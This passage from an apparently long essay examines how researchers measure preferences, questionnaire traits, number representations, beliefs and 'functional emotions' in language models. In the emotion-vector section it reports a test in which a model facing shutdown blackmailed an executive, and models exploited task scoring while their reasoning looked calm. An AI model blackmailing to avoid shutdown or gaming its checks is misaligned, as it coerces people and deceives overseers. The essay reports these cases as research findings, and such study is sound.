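This is strong evidence against one version of the inner cause, a general desire for the outcome that also affects effort. A person who cared about saving 1,000 lives would presumably try harder to win. The models may have treated the sponsor as make-believe, but their work got worse for harmful causes, so they did not ignore what winning would fund. That drop also complicates the result. If Zhou and Ackerman had included a harmful cause in a model's utility scale, it might have ranked very low. Utility could then affect the work at that extreme, although training to avoid harm explains the drop at least as well.

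The fitted preferences may also influence some behaviour but not effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. They did not test the most capable models, so a larger model might behave differently.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

Researchers also score language models on questionnaires designed for people. A personality questionnaire might include the statement "I am talkative" and, elsewhere, "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, and researchers reverse the answers to the second so that both count toward one total.

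According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Average answers to opposing kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in human samples but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the models, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with anything, accounted for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people.

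A model that agrees with every item on a personality questionnaire gets a middling total, because its answers to the reversed items cancel the others. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the model was neither outgoing nor shy. In the notation used for perceived length, most of the variation would come from the response function g, and little from the trait the questionnaire was meant to measure.

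*Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, explains a more general requirement. A psychologist might assume that

answer = c + λT + error

where T is the trait, c is a starting level and λ is how strongly the question depends on the trait. To compare people with models, c and λ have to be the same for both. Otherwise two equal scores can go with different amounts of T, or a model's answer may not depend on T at all. This requirement, called measurement invariance, failed for a personality test that the paper examined. *GYROval* notes that researchers disagree about how strictly to apply it, and that a well-known index of human values fails it across countries. Still, a change from a negative to a positive correlation is a much more basic failure than small differences in c.

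Other results are more favourable to the questionnaires. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) found support for most of its hypotheses about the validity of answers from two GPT and two LLaMA models, and the newer models did better than their predecessors. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, the questionnaire in Cronbach and Meehl's example of the hunters and actors. Prompts meant to raise or lower a trait moved large models' scores in the expected direction 95–100% of the time. The models' answers to questions on the same scale tended to agree with one another about as well as people's answers do.

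These findings show that the models respond sensibly to the questions, but are weaker evidence that a model has the trait. A good actor told to seem anxious would also get a high anxiety score. Software can use the wording of a questionnaire alone to predict much of how its answers correlate, so we should expect a language model to reproduce those correlations whether or not it has the trait.

Evidence on emotion scales is thinner. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Coda-Forno and colleagues reworded an anxiety questionnaire and shuffled its answer options. Six of the 12 models gave acceptably consistent scores. Consistent scores are necessary for measuring anxiety, but a model could produce them by describing the same unworried character every time.

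### Why coherent choices have several explanations

Mazeika and colleagues take the coherence of the choices as evidence that models have values of their own and do not merely repeat opinions. But a program that always picks the option with more letters also chooses coherently, since its choices contain no cycles and a utility equal to the number of letters predicts them perfectly, and hardly anyone would say that it wants long sentences.

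A more plausible alternative for a language model is that it has learned how people usually rank outcomes. A good pollster can rank policies as an electorate would without sharing its views. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities and suggested that this is because their training text overlaps. That fits this alternative as well as it fits their own explanation.

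A fitted scale can be useful even if it is only a summary. A ranking of 500 outcomes takes about 3,800 bits to specify and could replace a list of 124,750 pairwise choices, so it may well be a real pattern in Dennett's sense. If the scale predicts new forced choices but not effort, advice or spending, we need not suppose that it describes more than a regularity in forced choices.

The case for an inner cause would be stronger if one scale predicted several unrelated kinds of behaviour, and if a single change to the scale changed them all. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. When asked open questions, the model named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 36.6% before. These results would suggest a common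 cause if the retraining had changed the utilities of the options in the open questions and the model's answers had changed with them.

The fictional reading would gain support if each format needed its own scale, for example one that values lives unequally for forced choices and another that values them equally when the model can be neutral. An engineer could use whichever scale predicted the relevant behaviour without believing that either was real. Mallory's (2023) *Fictionalism about Chatbots* extends a similar idea to conversation, treating our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

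### Believers by interpretation

Interpretationists do not think finding the cause is necessary. They hold, roughly, that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to cases where a model invents a name and uses it to refer to something new. They argue that it is easier to explain this behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of the model's workings, and that interpretationists should count it as evidence that models have such states.

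Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman call their version objective interpretationism. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which he says exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. In his view, beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, even if no structured representation inside the system corresponds to them. Pauldfr replied that when we infer that tectonic plates exist, we usually take them to have causal powers, which seems to be more than Goldstein requires of a belief.

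Interpretationism has a good answer to the letter-counting program, since a desire for long sentences explains nothing that counting letters does not. It also needs more than coherence, because, as Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, we can make any behaviour look rational by ascribing strange enough beliefs and preferences, so we need a standard for what the system ought to believe in its circumstances. By that standard, Zhou and Ackerman's result should trouble an interpretationist too, because a rational agent that wanted 1,000 people to live, and believed that better work would save them, would do better work if it could.

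Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* why varied tests matter even to researchers who can look inside a model. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it. We tell acceptance from belief by varying the stakes and the available evidence, because belief should respond mainly to the evidence.

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that lack them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words would have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the answer "A" does not state a preference, although researchers can still fit a scale to such answers. Chalmers,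 in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes an intermediate position, ascribing "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the systems we talk to.

Goldstein and Chalmers both assign these states to individual conversations rather than to the model as a whole. This affects what a fitted utility could be measuring, because Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from many separate conversations. If a model picks the kayak 84% of the time, its preference might vary within every conversation, as in Thurstone's model. Alternatively, 84% of conversations might produce a firm preference for the kayak and 16% for the ten dollars. Asking the question several times in each conversation could help to distinguish these possibilities, if the later answers did not simply repeat the first.

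## Quantities found inside AI systems

Researchers infer utilities from an AI system's answers alone, but they can also examine the processing behind those answers, in far more detail than a brain scanner allows. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which alters it. Anyone who has the model can record these numbers, change some of them and run the model again.

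### Probes and steering

A probe is a rule that calculates a value from a model's activations. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add the results. Steering means changing the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. Suppose that a toy model has only two, and that they take these values when it reads about three lines:

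| Line | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 1 | 0 |
| 200 mm | 2 | 1 |
| 400 mm | 4 | 2 |

A probe that multiplies the first activation by 100 and ignores the second gives the exact length in millimetres. A probe that reads only the second gives the exact number of doublings from 100 mm, which is a logarithmic scale like Fechner's.

Steering can show which activation the model relies on. We could let the model read about the 200 mm line, change the second activation from 1 to 2, and ask how long the line was. If it answers "400 mm", the second activation controls the answer. If it still answers "200 mm", the second activation doesn't affect this answer, even though a probe can read a length from it.

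### A model that keeps track of line length

A language model can also work out a length that is not given in its input. In old emails and printed code, lines often break before they exceed a fixed number of characters. To predict the breaks, a model has to track the length of the current line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

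Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. A linear probe at an early layer predicted the number of characters in the line so far, accounting for 98.5% of the variation. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a curve that twisted through about six dimensions, rather than a straight line. The researchers explain that a curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct without needing very large activations for the longest lines. This shape also lets the model detect that the end of the line is near, by rotating the curve for the current count against the one for the line's permitted width.

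To test whether the model used this curve, the researchers took a line that had reached 42 characters, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the activations for 42 with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse at line breaks but had little effect elsewhere. The count is therefore a hypothetical construct that has passed a demanding test, because it exists before the response and changing it changes the response.

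Gurnee and colleagues produced a kind of illusion by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum example. In files that record changes to computer code, these characters mark a place where a count of characters might restart. The insertion didn't change the line's length, but it disrupted the model's prediction of the line break. The parts of the model that normally connect one line break to the previous one now also connected to the "@@". Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones came mostly from code. Inserting "@@" also changed the model's answers when it was asked which of two pieces of text was shorter.

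The paper does not claim that this disruption works like the Müller-Lyer illusion. But access to the model's internals makes it possible to locate where the disruption begins, which is the step where the model works out lengths (part of f in the chain's notation). People still disagree about where the effect of the fins arises in the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### Whether the spacing is logarithmic

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, asked whether language models space numbers as Fechner thought people space sensations. They had six models process numbers of very different sizes, then used two methods to reduce the activations to positions on a line. One method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the numbers' values. The other uses the values to find a direction along which the activations closely track them.

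They then measured the factor by which the gaps grow from one power of ten to the next. The factor is 10 if the spacing is even, as on a ruler, and 1 if the spacing is logarithmic, because all the gaps are then equal. A factor below 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic.

| Model | Growth factor, direction of greatest variation | Growth factor, direction fitted to the values |
|---|---|---|
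| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |

The spacing of numbers in Mistral is almost exactly logarithmic by one method, while the other finds gaps that widen as the numbers grow, though this second estimate is very imprecise. The results differ partly because each method used the layer where it worked best. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer the first method because the second is fitted to the numbers' values, which can distort the spacing. Their choice is reasonable for describing the activations, but the model may not use the direction in which the activations vary most.

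The compressed spacing of numbers in Pythia may reflect their written length as much as their size. In a control test that replaced numbers with random strings of letters, using longer strings for larger numbers, the strings also fell into a clear order, with a growth factor of 0.53.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the overall distances between activations, which avoided having to choose a direction. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing for numbers, durations and distances at every layer in the main analysis of a Llama and a Mistral model. A Qwen model showed the same pattern for numbers. A possible reason is that small numbers are much more common than large ones, so representing them more finely is more useful. Cacioli confirmed the difference in frequency in six million examples from web text, but he did not vary the training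 text to test the explanation. He also notes that other smooth forms of compression would give similar results.

Models may encode years on a similar scale. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports that all ten models it examined encode a year, to some extent, by the logarithm of its distance from 2025.

The logarithmic spacing was a poor guide to behaviour. When Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight", Llama had a Weber fraction of about 20%, within the human range. Mistral's was 53%, although its numbers had the same spacing. Both models performed at chance for durations and distances. But those questions mixed units, and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were quite different, so the models may have failed at converting units.

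The steering results also complicate the case for Fechner's law. At an early layer, changing the activations in the direction of larger numbers shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, four times as much as changing them in random directions. At a late layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The late layers might use magnitude in a way this test doesn't detect, but nobody has shown that they use it to compare quantities.

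### The choice of scale returns

Reading a model's activations solves part of the problem that Nora and Omar posed, because we can trace the whole route from text to answer. Even if two models always gave the same answers, we could check whether their activations differed and use steering to see which differences mattered.

Choosing a probe partly restores the freedom to rescale S. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers, and it fitted their logarithms perfectly at every layer. With so many weights, a probe could probably have fitted the numbers themselves, or their squares, just as well.

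Testing a probe on new material is a useful check. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes on numbers written in ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both notations accounted for over 99.8% of the variation in the numbers' logarithms. One trained only on ordinary notation accounted for 56% when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation accounted for 34% when tested on ordinary notation.

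Yuchi and colleagues also found that Mistral correctly identified the larger of two numbers in different notations 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while a probe of its activations did so 96% of the time. A probe can extract information that the model never uses, as they acknowledge, so this result does not establish that Mistral knew the answer but could not express it.

Steering and similar interventions give better evidence that a model uses a quantity it represents. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that a Qwen model represents numbers on a curve but compares two numbers using a single direction for each. In their example, they copy activations from a run comparing 60 and 10 into a run comparing 3 and 10. The model then answers that 3 is larger, because the copied activations mark the first number as larger. Altering only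 the position along one of the directions also changed the model's answers. Haiku, in contrast, uses the curve itself to track line length, so the structure a model uses depends on the task.

Once we know which direction a model uses, we still have to number the positions along it. We could record each position as p or as e^p. We have good reason to prefer p, because the model combines activations by adding them, and equal steps in p are equal amounts to add. But p measures activations, much as millimetres measure distance along the cortex. Treating equal steps in p as equal differences in apparent size requires the same further assumption as it did for the brain.

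Torgerson's problem also applies to language models. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that altering the difference between the logarithms of two numbers, or of their units, affects which quantity a model picks. But we can again describe the model as comparing either differences or ratios.

### When a representation counts as a belief

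A model can represent that one line is longer than another without believing it, for example when it is writing about a character who is mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** what the representation indicates is generally true.
- **Coherence:** if it strongly supports "A is longer than B", it does not also support "B is longer than A".
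- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its answers.

The criteria work better together than separately. Yuchi and colleagues' probe for Mistral was accurate, but this did not show that the model used what the probe found. A probe that detected what most people believe would also be accurate about most subjects, but its results might be only weakly related to what the model believes.

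A representation may meet all four criteria without being one of the model's beliefs. For example, a model writing a detective story needs an accurate and coherent representation of what the detective knows, and relies on it to continue the story. Interpretationists such as Goldstein could object that the criteria are too demanding, because on their view failing to find a uniform representation would not show that a model lacks beliefs.

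In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes the broader aim of explaining a system's workings in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a room is warm, wanting it to be warm, or thinking it 70% likely to be warm. He would like "thought logging", a record of all of a system's relevant attitudes over time.

A probe that detects "the room is warm" does not show which attitude, if any, the model has towards that proposition. Steering the model by strengthening the representation might show this. If the model then suggests opening a window, the representation works like a belief, and if it suggests turning up the heating, the representation works more like a desire. But a log of the model's attitudes would also have to distinguish them from those it ascribes to a user or a character, which is harder because both can affect what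 it writes.

It is easier to justify a scale for degrees of belief than for perceived length, because the probabilities of a statement and its denial must add up to 1, which rules out many scales. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, for example, we can't just square them, because 0.64 and 0.04 do not add up to 1. Von Kries could still point out that we might square the numbers and require their square roots to add up to 1 instead.

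### Emotion vectors

In 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes their method and repeats part of it. The Anthropic team had Sonnet write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. To find the vector for fear, for example, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about fear, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text. The resulting emotion vector can be used both as a probe and to steer the model.

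Some of the readings look like a psychophysical function. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell as the dose of the painkiller Tylenol a user reported taking increased from 500 mg to 16,000 mg.

The vectors also affected behaviour. In one test, a model acting as an email assistant learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of cases. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. In another test, the model was given programming tasks that it could pass only by exploiting how they were scored, and strengthening "desperate" made it exploit the scoring more often. The blackmail test used an early version of the model, and The Decoder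 reports that the released version rarely behaves this way.

Anger had a less regular effect. Strengthening it moderately made blackmail more common, but at high levels the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. From the blackmail rate alone, we might mistake very strong anger for weak anger.

Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not trained as an assistant, using newly generated stories. The main difference among the emotion vectors again correlated with how pleasant people rate the emotions (0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study). A second difference, in emotional arousal, appeared only with the full set of emotions and in late layers, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

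The correlation with pleasantness was already 0.48 in the fixed list of numbers that represents each word before the model processes any context, which suggests that some of the structure comes from the meanings of emotion words. Hollowell cites work by Jeong in which implementation choices could reduce the correlation between studies' results to about 0.02 to 0.03.

Emotion representations also cannot explain every difference in behaviour. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) examined twelve models. Two of them had largely the same emotion representations but differed in how readily they complied with requests, and this difference arose later in processing than those representations. Similarly, two people can have the same f but different response functions.

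Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accepts part of the case for Claude's "functional emotions". He argues that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how a creature deals with it. The vectors partly do the first, but he finds that they change what Claude writes without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. Someone who believes models have emotions could reply that an emotion in such a different system need not do everything ours do, but they should then say in advance which effects are essential.

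*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Human writing is full of information about how fear, anger and shame are related, so a model that learns to predict writing will learn those relations whether or not it has emotions. Steering does not refute this explanation, because a model has to represent desperation to predict what a desperate person does next, and strengthening that representation should produce more desperate behaviour. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* recounts that Sonnet represented the emotions of different characters separately, which also fits this explanation.

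In the blackmail test, the desperate character was the assistant itself, and it made the decisions. This is good evidence that the representation causes behaviour. It is less convincing as evidence that the system has an emotion, because the model could be predicting its own character in the same way as anyone else's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* calls for evidence of states that track the system's own history and circumstances, and that the emotion concepts in its training text do not fully explain.

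### Whether models can report what is inside them

AI models' answers to questions about their own feelings are weak evidence on their own, because models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, and developers then train them further in how to respond. This training could lead a model to output "I feel anxious" or "I have no feelings" without any process that checks its internal state.

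*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret such answers, even for perceived length. Watanabe showed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 new drawings of 25 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure. When asked which line "is actually longer", or the equivalent for other figures, the models gave the illusory answer in 0.4–13% of cases, depending on the model and whether it could reason first. When Watanabe told them the truth and asked how the figure looked, the rate rose to 71–89%.

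People make the same distinction after measuring the lines. Whenever Sonnet said that one of the Müller-Lyer lines looked longer, it picked the one that looks longer to people, even when Watanabe swapped the fins. But both models reported an illusory triangle in 90% to 100% of cases when he had rearranged a well-known figure so that people would not see one. They had apparently recognised the figure and given the usual answer. Watanabe concludes that he cannot tell from his data whether the models' other answers reflect how they process the drawings or what they have learned about how people describe them.

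A better test makes the correct answer depend on something inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. On some trials he injected a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on control trials he injected nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, but it detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials even with the most effective settings.

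The controls matter because a model that always reported a thought would appear to detect every injection. The timing also matters because, in the successful trials, Opus reported an injection before naming the concept or writing anything else that could have revealed the injection.

Researchers have since made the test stricter. Under the grading rules in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model injected with "bread" gets no credit for saying that it detects some bread, or that it is having its usual thoughts about bread. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used controls for half its trials and added a version in which the model reads a transcript of the test and judges whether an injection occurred. It concludes that the introspection does not depend on what the injected thought is about. If so, a model might notice a disturbance without being able to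 identify it, much as a person might notice that a line had changed but not whether it had grown or shrunk.

These experiments show that some of a model's reports depend on its internal states, which a conversation about feelings alone cannot show. But noticing an injected concept is different from correctly reporting an ordinary state, and neither ability shows that a model can report how strong a state is.

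Kalfus (2026), in *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)*, tested the effect of a model's stated beliefs about itself. He gave two models a 975-word argument that language models cannot feel emotion, and both agreed with it. He injected an emotion vector while the model processed a prewritten answer on a neutral subject, such as how a door latch works, then asked whether it had felt anything. Injecting the vector only during the neutral passage reduces the chance that the vector simply makes the final answer sound emotional. Kalfus also trained one copy of one of the models to deny having emotions and, for comparison, another copy to deny that it could count letters.

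Both models accepted the argument, which is a reason for caution because the argument might change what a model says about its feelings without changing the feelings, if there are any. A model's silence about a feeling doesn't prove that the feeling is absent either. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened "desperate" in the programming test, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

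### A cause of behaviour and a feeling

If further experiments confirm that the "desperate" vector picks out a single state that causes blackmail, cheating and much else, that state would be as real as Haiku's count of characters. Whether the state is felt, meaning that there is something it is like for the model to be in it, would be a separate question. Hardly anyone thinks that Haiku must experience the length of a line to count its characters.

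For a dualist, activations, like brain scans, can at most accompany a feeling. A dualist can consistently believe that language models have feelings or that they have none. But Fechner could generalise from himself to other people only by assuming that they shared his physiology, an assumption nobody can make about a language model.

To a behaviourist, calling a model desperate describes how it behaves, so the only question is whether its behaviour is varied and consistent enough to justify the word. A behaviourist may well give the same answer as Gross for now, but would have to change it if a later model behaved as desperate people do in every relevant way.

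Someone who treats feelings as theoretical constructs will ask what a feeling in an AI system would explain, since activations already account for the steering results. Those who believe that AI systems have feelings can answer that nerve cells might account for how people behave in pain, yet we don't conclude that people feel nothing. Sceptics can reply that each of us starts from our own pain and infers that other people feel it too because they are built like us.

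A fictionalist can call a model desperate without deciding whether it has feelings. This view is enough for Anthropic's proposal to use the vectors as an early warning of dangerous behaviour, because the warning would be just as useful if the model felt nothing.

Realists who identify S with a physical state disagree about which features of that state matter. If a feeling consists in what a state does, each new effect the state is found to have on attention or motivation would strengthen the case that models have feelings, but if a feeling also requires a living body, steering a model could not establish that it has any.

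The distinction matters for AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can fare well or badly in a way that matters for their own sake. Many people think suffering matters because of how it feels, and on that view a high "desperate" reading is not enough to show that a model is suffering. A low reading would not rule out suffering either, because the vector came from stories about human emotions and might miss a state that has no human counterpart. Those who think desires are enough for welfare may not require feelings, but they need evidence that the desires belong to the system and not to a character it portrays.

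Even if the readings did reflect felt distress, we would need to know whether distress comes in amounts that can be added. If it can only be ranked from less to more, we could not add up the readings to find out which of two ways of running a model causes less distress, just as we could not average pain scores to find out which treatment was better.
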